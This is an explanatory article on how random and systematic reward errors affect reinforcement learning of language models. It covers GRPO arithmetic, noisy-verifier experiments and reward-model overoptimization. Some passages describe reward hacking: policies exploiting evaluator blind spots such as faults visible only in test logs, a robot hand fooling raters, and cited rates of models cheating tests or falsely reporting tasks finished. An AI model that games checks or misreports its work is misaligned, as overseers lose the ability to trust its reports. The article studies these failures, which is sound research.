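# Random reward noise and reward errors that follow what evaluators cannot check

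## Rewards, evaluators and two kinds of error

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its outputs. A person or a program gives each output a number called a reward, and a training procedure adjusts the system to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning after first training the model to predict ordinary text.

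The scores are sometimes wrong. People misread things, and automatic checkers make stranger mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes programs that may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", and AI judges that approve a response containing only a colon.

How much harm wrong scores do depends on what they have in common. The usual claim is that errors unrelated to what the system does mostly cancel over many training examples, while errors that follow what the evaluator cannot check keep favoring outputs that appear correct over outputs that are correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a blunt early account of the second kind of error in *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and that a system that learns faithfully from their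 ratings learns the errors too.

### The training loop

Suppose a developer gives a coding assistant a programming task. The assistant edits the code, runs the tests and writes a short report on what it did. It attaches the test log, which shows which tests passed and which failed. A busy reviewer reads the report and clicks "approve", which gives a reward of 1, or "reject", which gives 0.

The assistant is the policy, which means the system in training, treated as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Given the same task twice, it may write a careful fix the first time and a half-finished one the second. The reviewer is the evaluator, the general term for whatever assigns the reward.

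In each round of training, the policy samples several outputs for a task and the evaluator scores them. An update then changes the policy's parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its probabilities. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the update as the product of the direction to move the parameters to make an output more likely and a number for how good that output was. The output becomes more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

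That number is usually the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward of all the outputs sampled for the same task. Suppose the assistant writes four reports on one task and the reviewer approves three. The average is 0.75, so each approved report counts for +0.25 and the rejected one for −0.75. If the reviewer approves all four, every report counts for zero and the policy learns nothing from that task. (GRPO, an algorithm popular for training reasoning models, also divides these numbers by the spread of the scores.)

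Whether the code works affects the update only through the reviewer's clicks. We therefore distinguish the true reward, which is the score an output deserves by the designer's intent, from the given reward, which is the score the evaluator gives. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

Some training runs add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the model it started from. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model to measure the distance. Lambert reports that the penalty has become less common and that many setups for training reasoning models switch it off.

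### Direct scores and learned scores

The reviewer in the example scores each report directly. A program can also do the scoring, by comparing a final answer with an answer key or running the assistant's code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and the program a verifier. A verifier is cheap and needs no human annotation, and according to Gupta and Joshi, researchers widely assumed it would be hard to game.

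The other route uses a trained model as the evaluator, because a training run can go through thousands or even millions of batches of outputs, too many for people to read. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People look at a limited number of outputs, typically in pairs, and indicate which one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, so that it predicts how well a person would like any given output. The policy then goes through the loop described above, with the reward model as its evaluator.

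The comparisons turn into scores by way of a simple assumption. The reward model gives each output a score, and the predicted chance that a person prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and a response that leads by 2.2 points has about a 90% chance. The reward model is fitted by adjusting it until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

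Errors can enter RLHF at two points. The reviewer can prefer the worse report, and the reward model can mispredict the reviewer's preference. No human reads the reports in the final step, so the reward model's mistakes persist until developers collect new comparisons.

Developers combine the two routes. Lambert notes that reasoning models trained extensively with RLVR still receive a large amount of RLHF training.

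### The given reward in three parts

For a task x and an output y, the score on any one occasion splits up like this:

given reward = true reward(x, y) + b(x, y) + noise

In the example, the true reward is 1 if the code does what the task asked and 0 if it doesn't. Defining the reward this way is a choice, as Gupta and Joshi point out. A designer who also cares about sound reasoning would count a right answer reached through faulty steps as wrong.

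The middle term, b, is the bias. If the same evaluator scored the same output many times, with no memory of the earlier times, b would be the average given reward minus the true reward. The noise is the remaining error on any single occasion. It averages to zero for each output because b already includes the average error. The equation holds for any evaluator, so the only thing of interest is how b changes from one output to the next.

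Suppose the reviewer judges every report correctly and then, one time in ten, clicks the wrong button. A working fix deserves 1 and earns 0.9 on average, so b is −0.1. A broken fix deserves 0 and earns 0.1 on average, so b is +0.1. It may look odd that a plain slip of the hand has a bias at all. The reason is that a score of 0 or 1 can only be wrong in one direction. But b has one value for every working fix and one value for every broken fix, whatever else is in the report. That is what makes this a random error: its chance depends only on whether the output is correct, and on nothing else about it. (The gap between 0.9 and 0.1 is Youden's J, a standard measure of how well a test separates good cases from bad ones.)

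A systematic error depends on some further property of the task or the output, so it tends to recur when that property does. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Their examples include a verifier that accepts any output containing a certain keyword, and one that accepts any number close enough to the right answer. The property that sets off the error, such as the keyword, is its trigger. A systematic error need not happen every time its trigger is present. If a reviewer misses a certain kind of fault four times in five and makes no other mistakes, b is 0.8 on outputs with that fault and 0 on the others.

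*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) builds a practical difference between noise and this kind of bias into its model of human judges. Asking a person the same question enough times averages out the noise in their answers. With the misclicking reviewer, the majority of nine independent clicks on one report would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Where the person is systematically wrong, repeating the question doesn't help, and the only way around the error is to ask different questions.

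### Two reviewers with the same error rate

A second reviewer reads every report carefully and never clicks the wrong button, but never opens the test log. Suppose the assistant submits 1,000 reports. In 700, the fix works. In 200, the fix is broken and the report shows it, for instance by mentioning a step the assistant left unfinished. In the last 100, the report reads well, and only the log shows that tests failed.

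| Kind of report | Number | Misclicking reviewer approves (on average) | Log-skipping reviewer approves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix works | 700 | 630 | 700 |
| Fix broken, fault shows in the report | 200 | 20 | 0 |
| Fix broken, fault shows only in the log | 100 | 10 | 100 |

Both reviewers are wrong on 100 reports, an error rate of 10%. The misclicking reviewer produces 70 false negatives (correct outputs that the evaluator rejects) and 30 false positives (wrong outputs that the evaluator rewards), spread over all three rows in proportion to each row's size. The log-skipping reviewer produces 100 false positives, all in the bottom row. That row is a blind spot, a class of faults that an evaluator regularly fails to notice. For this reviewer, b is 1 in the bottom row and 0 in the other two.

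Separate false positive and false negative rates don't show whether an evaluator's errors are random or come from a blind spot. The log-skipping reviewer approves a third of the broken fixes and rejects none of the working ones. A reviewer who approved a third of the broken fixes at random and all of the working ones would have the same two rates but no blind spot. Published rates for automatic verifiers have the same limit. Gupta and Joshi cite figures for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of math problems. A rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. These rates are good reason to worry about the language model, but they don't show which wrong answers it accepted.

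Real human raters resemble both reviewers. Casper and colleagues model human feedback as a function of the rater, the example and random noise, but they note that this is too simple, partly because raters may see only part of what happened. In one case they describe, developers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using human ratings of two-dimensional images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of toward the object, because the raters could not tell the difference.

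Carelessness can produce systematic errors as well as random ones. Both reviewers in the example are in a hurry, but one of them saves time in the same way every time. Casper and colleagues note that evaluators often earn a fixed sum per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners, and that mistakes can correlate across annotators. A whole team on the same deadline could easily skip the same file.

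Code is prone to this sort of blind spot. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of human judges who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether or how it will run. Reports like those in the bottom row also occur in practice. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own results from spring 2026 on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported the task as finished in 29% of samples. These figures are surely too high for everyday work, because the tasks left no honest way to succeed.

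### What an error rate leaves out

An error rate depends on both the evaluator and the particular batch of outputs. If the assistant had written no reports with log-only faults, an audit would have found no errors by the log-skipping reviewer. Now suppose a later batch again has 700 working fixes, but 50 of the broken ones have a visible fault and 250 have a fault that shows only in the log. The misclicking reviewer is still wrong on 10% of reports, but the log-skipping reviewer is now wrong on 25%, even though that reviewer works the same way as before.

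Automatic evaluators have a similar problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without an answer key. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model generating them got stronger. They add that almost every error rate in the literature was measured on a fixed set of outputs, whereas outputs keep changing during training.

Irving raises the same problem for debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue and a human judges the points that remain in dispute. Even if humans are wrong on only a small share of the questions they normally receive, trained debaters could end up sending them almost only questions they get wrong.

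In Egashira and colleagues' training runs, the specific pattern of errors determined how training turned out, and the overall error rate did not. A pattern's effect depends partly on whether the policy can produce what triggers the errors. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. If a reviewer approves every fix to one old module, broken or not, the error is systematic, but the developer assigns the tasks and the assistant cannot bring that module into the others. The assistant does choose the wording of every report, so it could repeatedly trigger errors that depend on wording.

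## Why independent errors mostly cancel, and what they still cost

A policy cannot learn to trigger random errors, because no wording or format gets undeserved approvals more often than another. Random errors still sometimes push the policy in the wrong direction, but over many outputs these pushes mostly cancel. The lasting effect is slower and less certain learning.

### Scores with noise that averages to zero

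Suppose a rater scores reports from 0 to 10 and is a little inconsistent. A report that deserves a 7 gets a 6 on some days and an 8 on others, and averages 7. As in the training loop described earlier, each report contributes to the update in proportion to its score, in the direction that makes the report more likely:

contribution = (given reward − baseline) × direction

The given reward is the true reward plus noise, so the contribution equals its value under perfect scoring plus an extra term, noise × direction. For any particular report, the direction is fixed and the noise averages to zero, so the extra term does too. The average update, known as the policy gradient, is therefore exactly the same as with perfect scores.

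The noise does add variance, though, which makes any single update less reliable. When rewards are averaged over a batch, this extra scatter shrinks with the square root of the number of outputs, so the average over 100 outputs has a tenth of the scatter of a single output. A developer can compensate with larger batches or smaller steps.

The noise cancels only if it averages to zero for each output, not just over the whole batch. A rater who scores long reports one point too high and short reports one point too low may have an average error of zero, but every batch will push the policy toward longer reports.

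### Verdicts with random flips

Right-or-wrong verdicts can't have noise of this kind, as the misclicking reviewer showed. Suppose an evaluator rejects 20% of correct outputs and approves 20% of wrong ones, at random. A correct output then earns 0.8 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.2. The gap is 0.6, where perfect scoring would give a gap of 1. In general the gap is Youden's J:

J = 1 − false negative rate − false positive rate

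J is 1 for a perfect evaluator, 0 for one that approves correct and wrong outputs equally often, and −1 for one that is always wrong. The rule-based checker that Gupta and Joshi cite for MATH-500 has a J of about 0.90, and the language model they compare it with has a J of about 0.50.

Only the gap affects training, because the baseline removes any reward that all outputs share. If half of the outputs are correct, the average given reward in the example is 0.5. A correct output then counts for +0.3 on average instead of the +0.5 it would get under perfect scoring, and a wrong output counts for −0.3 instead of −0.5. The expected update points in the right direction but is only 60% as long as it should be.

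Out of 100 such outputs, about 80 get a push in the right direction, either because they are correct and approved or because they are wrong and rejected. The other 20 get an equally strong push in the wrong direction, which cancels 20 of the good pushes and leaves a net of 60, give or take 8. With 10,000 outputs, the net is 6,000, give or take 80. More data makes the direction of the update more certain, but the net push is still about 40% smaller than it would be without errors.

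The error rates can vary from question to question, as they do in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026). This is harmless as long as J stays positive on each question, because training compares an output only with other outputs for the same question. The policy learns less from questions with a low J.

Real training algorithms depart from this arithmetic in two ways. Gupta and Joshi note that scaling by J is exact only for methods that subtract the mean, and GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores, which the flips change. Many algorithms also use clipping, a cap on how far one update can move an output's probability. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) point out that clipping limits simple scaling arguments like this one.

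### Comparisons with random flips

In RLHF, if each recorded choice between two outputs has a fixed chance f of being the wrong way round, then

recorded chance that A wins = f + (1 − 2f) × true chance that A wins

When f is 20%, a 90% favorite wins only 74% of the recorded comparisons, and an even match stays even. If f is below one half, the better output remains the favorite in every pair.

However, the flips shrink the differences the reward model learns. They turn a 90% favorite, which leads by 2.2 points on the usual scale, into a 74% favorite, which leads by only about 1.05. Larger leads shrink more. The flips reduce a 99% favorite's lead from 4.6 points to about 1.35, and no lead can appear larger than 1.39. As a result, a huge difference in quality looks only slightly bigger than a moderate one.

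If people compare every pair of outputs equally often, a reward model that fits a separate score to each output ranks the outputs by how many comparisons they won. Random flips in the comparison results shrink the gaps between those win counts but don't change the ranking, as long as there are enough comparisons for chance to even out. With fewer comparisons, the reward model can learn some of the noise.

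### Speed and endpoint

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether random errors only slow learning down or also change where it ends. They build a mathematical model of GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards. It follows one number for a single task: p, the chance that the policy's output is wrong. In its simplest form, the model is

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

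Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and σ is the spread of the given rewards, which GRPO divides by. The remaining factors make learning slow when the policy is almost always right or almost always wrong. This is because the policy learns from a group of outputs only if the group contains both correct and wrong ones, and because a given change in the model's parameters moves a probability less when that probability is already close to 0 or 1.

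Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is above zero, p falls toward 0 and the policy learns the task. If J is exactly zero, p does not move systematically. If J is below zero, p rises toward 1 and the policy learns to get the task wrong.

As long as J is positive, its size affects only the speed of training. The share of wrong outputs stops changing only at 0 or 1, whatever J is, so noisy training eventually reaches the same end point as clean training. Rad and colleagues, who call this "rate, not fate", estimate that training with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as clean training.

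That estimate is reasonable in the middle of training and too optimistic near the end. For the evaluator with 20% errors of each kind, the equation gives 60% of the clean learning speed when half of the policy's outputs are wrong, 41% when a tenth are wrong, and 15% when one in a hundred is wrong. The slowdown comes from σ, the spread of the scores. With perfect scoring, σ shrinks as nearly all outputs become correct, and dividing by it amplifies the remaining signal. An evaluator with false negatives keeps rejecting some correct outputs, so σ never gets small.

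According to the late-stage formulas in Rad and colleagues, the share of wrong outputs falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time when there are no false negatives, so cutting it to a hundredth takes ten times as long. With false negatives, the share falls only in inverse proportion to training time, so the same cut takes a hundred times as long, which is longer than most developers would wait.

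### Tests on code

To check the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 10,000 Python problems. They treated the unit test results as the truth, then flipped each output's verdict independently at set rates. They used no KL penalty and ran every condition five times, for 1,410 steps. The table gives the share of 594 held-out problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved on its first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

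| J | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Solved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Accuracy moved in the predicted direction, rising for every positive J, barely changing when J was zero and collapsing when J was negative. The claim about the endpoint remains untested because training stopped after two passes through the problems, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about what would have happened with more training.

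The bottom row fits the equation less well. A J of −0.1 is a weak signal, so the equation predicts a slow decline, but the model lost almost all of its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest this is partly because a worsening policy may write longer answers. The training software gives zero to any answer that hits the length limit, so longer answers would add false negatives and push J down further.

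The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, and the run with false positives did worse. Rad and colleagues connect this to their late-stage formulas, but those formulas predict the opposite, with faster progress when there are no false negatives. The early part of the same equation explains the result better. Suppose 13 of every 100 outputs are correct, roughly the model's starting level on the held-out problems. If the evaluator rejects 70% of correct outputs and makes no other mistakes, it gives about 4 rewards, all for correct outputs. If it accepts 70% of wrong outputs instead, it gives about 74 rewards, 61 of them for wrong outputs. The spread of the scores is then more than twice as large, and because GRPO divides by that spread, the policy learns less than half as fast.

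On this account, false positives do more harm than false negatives only while fewer than half of the policy's outputs are correct. The two do equal harm at exactly half, and false negatives do more harm above that. I'd treat this as a prediction of the model, since nobody in these experiments trained a policy past the halfway point at equal J.

Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, in 25 combinations, but their design can't answer the question. They made one random decision about false negatives and one about false positives for each group of outputs. If either error occurs alone, every output in the group gets the same score and the policy learns nothing from that group. Swapping the two rates therefore makes no difference to training, apart from the effect of a small penalty for badly formatted answers.

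### How much random error training tolerates

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained the larger Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 math problems with some verdicts randomly flipped. Each flip applied to a whole question, so every correct answer to it earned 0 and every wrong answer earned 1. With 40% of questions flipped, J is 0.2, but the model still improved from about 5% to a peak of 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. With 50% flipped, J is zero, and training failed.

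The same parameters produce the answers to every question, so errors can cancel across questions as well as across repeated attempts at the same question. Errors must have cancelled across questions in this experiment, because the policy probably saw few questions twice. The published curves cover 150 steps of at most 128 questions each, which is fewer than 20,000 of the 57,000 questions.

A J of 0.2 should also have slowed learning to about a fifth of its usual speed, but scores leveled off within those 150 steps. Lv and colleagues suspect that undeserved rewards do less harm than they seem to. A solution with the wrong final answer can still contain good reasoning, which the reward reinforces.

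Plesner and colleagues ran a similar test on code, training Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. They flipped the test results of whole groups of outputs and redrew the flips each time a problem came up. A whole-group flip reverses the sign of every output's contribution but keeps its size, so with flip rate p the average contribution is exactly (1 − 2p) times the clean one, before clipping and formatting penalties. Late in training, the average score was within 1 point of the clean score of 89.0% for flip rates up to 20%, and 2 points below it at 30%. The best score was 8.3 points below the clean run's best at a 40% flip rate and about 30 points below it at 50%.

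The experiments were small, with 90 test problems and three to six runs per setting. At a 20% flip rate, the data are compatible with anything from a 2.9-point loss to a 1.8-point gain. Some of the apparent tolerance may also come from formatting. Answers without a proper code block lost a quarter of a point whether or not the verdicts were flipped, so even at a 50% flip rate the model had a reliable signal about formatting. Plesner and colleagues could not separate gains in formatting from gains in coding.

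At 40%, the model mostly lost reliability. It solved 75.6% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 81.4% for the model trained with clean rewards, but the two models solved the same share when given 16 attempts.

The two groups disagree about errors that affect outputs one at a time. Lv and colleagues expected individual flips to slow learning but leave the final result almost unchanged, so they flipped rewards for whole questions instead. Plesner and colleagues found that individual errors did more damage than whole-group errors. Flipping 10% of whole-group results lowered Qwen3 8B's best score by about 1 point, while flipping 10% of individual outputs or individual test results lowered best scores by 3.0 to 4.6 points across two models. They ran each individual-flip condition only once or twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

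Flipping the verdict on a single program probably affects training differently from flipping a whole group's verdicts. Suppose a policy writes 16 correct programs for one problem. If the whole group is flipped, all 16 score 0, and because the scores are equal, they produce no update. If one verdict is flipped, 15 programs score 1 and one scores 0. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, which is now small, so the rejected program gets a weight of −3.75 and the others get +0.25 each. The error could have hit any of the 16, so these effects still average to zero, but they add variance on a problem the policy has already learned. This can happen more often as the policy improves, because more groups are entirely correct.

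### When slow learning becomes a lower score

If a developer plans a fixed number of training steps and noise halves the speed of learning, the model finishes with a lower score. It would have caught up eventually, but that makes little practical difference.

A KL penalty makes the loss permanent. Training settles where the penalty's pull toward the starting model balances the push from the rewards, and random errors weaken only the push. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that GRPO with a KL penalty converges to a strictly lower accuracy under random flips than under clean rewards. They also prove that the result is still better than the starting model if J is positive. The model of Rad and colleagues behaves the same way when they add a penalty.

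The size of the loss depends on how strong the penalty is. For a method that subtracts the mean and doesn't divide by the spread, training settles where

odds of a correct output = starting odds × exp(J / penalty weight)

With a penalty weight of 0.25, a policy that starts out correct 20% of the time reaches 93% under perfect scoring but only 73% under the evaluator with a J of 0.6. With a weaker penalty of 0.1, the figures are above 99.9% and about 99%. Rad, Lv, Plesner and their colleagues all trained with no KL penalty, so their results provide little evidence about runs that use a strong one.

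In their own experiments, El Mansouri and colleagues used a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty, without clipping. According to Gupta and Joshi, randomly flipping individual verdicts lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. The lack of clipping may explain part of the drop, since a short test that restored it raised the noisy result by about 6 points.

J can also be lower on particular questions than it is on average, and a high average over the whole dataset would not reveal this. If the answer key has a wrong entry, the checker rejects every correct answer to that question, so J there is zero at best. It is negative if the policy ever produces the wrong answer in the key.

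### Weak starting models

When Lv and colleagues repeated their experiment with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero at a flip rate of 30%. J is 0.4 at that rate, so in theory learning should have slowed but not collapsed. The much smaller Qwen-2.5-3B learned more slowly at a flip rate of 40% but didn't collapse, so size doesn't explain the difference. Even with clean rewards, Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than the Qwen models, and Lv and colleagues blame its weak reasoning.

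Variance could explain how weak reasoning leads to collapse. When a model is almost always wrong, clean scoring gives nearly every output a 0, so training changes the model little until it produces a correct answer. If the rewards are flipped on 30% of questions, wrong outputs get a 1 almost a third of the time, and the few informative rewards are easily lost among them. Even with perfect rewards, a model can't learn a task it never solves, because there is no correct output to reinforce.

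In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide with a harder kind of noise. Their wrong answer keys were drawn from the model's own most common mistakes. With up to 30% wrong keys, most models did about as well as with clean ones. Qwen models kept most of their gains on math and science even with 70% wrong keys. Llama models got worse once 50% of the keys were wrong, and so did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are probably rare in their training data. On math, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with wrong keys as with right ones, which suggests that it was memorizing answers.

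They then tried to repair the weakness before reinforcement learning by training Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion additional words and symbols of mathematical text, followed by worked examples with the reasoning written out. After this training, the model learned well even when 70% of the answer keys were wrong. Worked examples alone gave no meaningful improvement under that much noise. This is fairly strong evidence that tolerance for noise depends on what a model has learned beforehand, at least in math, the only subject in which they tried the repair.

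### Random rewards that raised scores

Shao and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarize, found a result that seems to contradict the theory. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had nothing to do with its answers. J is zero for such rewards, so the model should have learned nothing, but its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

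The effect was narrow. Llama and OLMo2, another model family, improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer math competition. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations.

Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping, which caps each update, can let random rewards strengthen habits the model already has. The rewards push up and down equally often, but the cap affects the two directions unequally. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing something like computer code, which happens to help it with math.

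Wu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of a problem, it reproduced the remainder 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that no model could have memorized, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

Chen and colleagues calculate that the clipping effect is too small to provide a learning signal. They also report gains from random rewards in some models outside the Qwen family, which they attribute to the strength of the starting model. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

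Memorization seems to explain a large part of the gains on MATH-500, since they mostly vanish on newer problems, but it probably doesn't explain all of them. Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking any answers, and its accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%. Later in training the score fell, as the model kept rethinking problems until it ran out of space to answer. A reward that carries no information about which answers are right can evidently still bring out abilities that a model already has.

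If a model improves with 40% of verdicts flipped, some of the gain may come from the 60% that were correct, and some might have come with any reward at all. Experiments on noise tolerance need to separate the two, which a run with purely random rewards on the same model and test can do. In the code experiments of Rad and colleagues, the model gained 0.6 points with random rewards, compared with 8.0 points with perfect verdicts.

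## How random labels become fixed errors in a reward model

Random errors cancel only if the evaluator makes a fresh one each time it scores an output. The misclicking reviewer does, so a broken fix that is approved today will probably be rejected tomorrow. But once a developer has fitted a reward model to the raters' labels, the model gives the same output the same score on every query, and any error the labels left in that score stays there. In the earlier equation, the raters' noise has become part of the bias, b.

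### From a misclick to a trigger

Suppose the training data contain 20 comparisons in which only one of the two reports includes the phrase "all steps complete". The phrase has nothing to do with quality, and the reports are equally good, so each choice is a coin flip. The report with the phrase will win at least 14 of the 20 comparisons about 6% of the time. If the data contain 1,000 such phrases, about 58 of them will win at least 14 of their 20 comparisons by luck.

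A reward model that fits these results gives a phrase with 14 wins a lead of about 0.85 points. No rater likes the phrase, but every report that contains it now scores higher. It has become the trigger of a systematic error, and the policy can easily learn to write it. (When Lv and colleagues flipped rewards by question, the policy had no such opening, because it couldn't choose its questions.)

Real labels are noisy enough for this to matter. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put typical agreement between human annotators at 60–75%. Some of the disagreement reflects differences in taste rather than error.

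### The best of n

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to search a reward model's errors. The policy generates n outputs for a task, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose all n outputs are equally good, and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The output with the highest score is then the one with the largest positive error. Its expected error is 1.54 points when n is 10 and 3.24 points when n is 1,000.

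On the usual scale, a lead of 3.24 points means a predicted 96% chance that a person prefers the winner to an output with an accurate score, but the real chance is 50%. The winner is badly overrated even though no rater was biased. New scores from unbiased raters would have an expected error of zero, but the reward model will overrate the winner by the same amount every time.

The choice does no harm here because all the outputs are equally good. When quality varies too, choosing the highest score favors both better outputs and larger errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that for independent normal errors, the expected gain in score divides between quality and error in proportion to their variances. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 1,000 outputs has an expected score 4.58 points above average, but its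 quality is only 2.29 points above average, compared with 3.24 under perfect scoring. A larger n still gives better outputs, but the score overstates their quality by a larger amount.

Because reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, it can also reach overrated outputs that the starting model would almost never write.

### Light and heavy tails

That fairly benign result depends on the shape of the errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as that value grows. Financial returns are a familiar example. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

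The penalty increases with KL divergence, a logarithmic measure of how much more likely the policy is than the starting model to produce the policy's outputs, in units called nats. Best-of-10 sampling gives a KL divergence of 1.4 nats from the starting model, and best-of-1,000 gives 5.9.

Suppose the chance of an error above t points is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. One output in a billion is then overrated by more than 1,000 points. A policy that writes such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, gains at least 10 points of average reward with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from that model. If it instead writes outputs with errors above a million points once in every 100,000 attempts, it gains at least as much with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normally distributed, writing outputs with errors above 1,000 points 1% of the time would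 require a divergence of around 5,000 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If the limit is small and true quality is light-tailed, that policy can't be much better than the starting model, however high its reward. The proof shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find them. The problem can't occur when the reward has a fixed maximum, as with a verifier that gives 0 or 1.

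For light-tailed errors they prove the opposite, that true quality rises without limit as the developer loosens the penalty. This requires true quality to have no upper bound and the errors to be independent of it. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate independence, and they give an example of how much that matters. Suppose scores are exact except for middling outputs, those within one standard deviation of average quality, whose scores have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average to zero at every level of quality. Yet nearly all of the very highest scores go to middling outputs with lucky errors, so true quality can't rise past the top of the middling range. (Kwa and colleagues say it falls back to the average, but this seems to overlook that selection also favors the best of the middling outputs.)

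Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found that if quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than error, selecting for a high score keeps improving true quality even when the two are correlated. They also constructed a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors tend to occur on the worst outputs, and the same selection drives true quality to its minimum.

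It is uncertain which kind of error real reward models make. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, would score too highly. The best text they found scored only about 1.9 points above average, and a policy that used it 1% of the time would gain 0.02 points while diverging from the original policy by 13 nats. But they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

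*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines the mistakes of a reward model trained in the standard way. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known better answers, the model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, by 3.8 points on average and by as much as 20. The researchers call this distribution heavy-tailed based on the shape of a histogram, but with 433 mistakes it's hard to say anything about the one-in-a-billion errors that matter for the theorem.

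### Measurements of overoptimization

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 family. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers and treated its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of them to train other reward models, nearly all much smaller. They then optimized a policy against the trained reward models and tracked its scores from both those models and the 6-billion-parameter model.

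The predicted reward kept rising. The true reward rose at first, then peaked and fell, a pattern known as overoptimization. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the true reward:

best-of-n: true reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the initial rise in true reward, and β describes the effect that eventually reverses it. Under best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α / 2β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

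More training comparisons gave a higher true reward and a smaller gap between the two scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. We would expect this if the errors come from accidental patterns in a particular dataset, because repeating the data adds no information about which patterns are accidental.

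The labels in this experiment contained no random flips, so overoptimization doesn't require noisy labels. The errors came from limited data and the limited capacity of the smaller models. Independent, normally distributed errors also can't explain why the true reward fell, since they only slow its rise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike anything in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it improves the answer.

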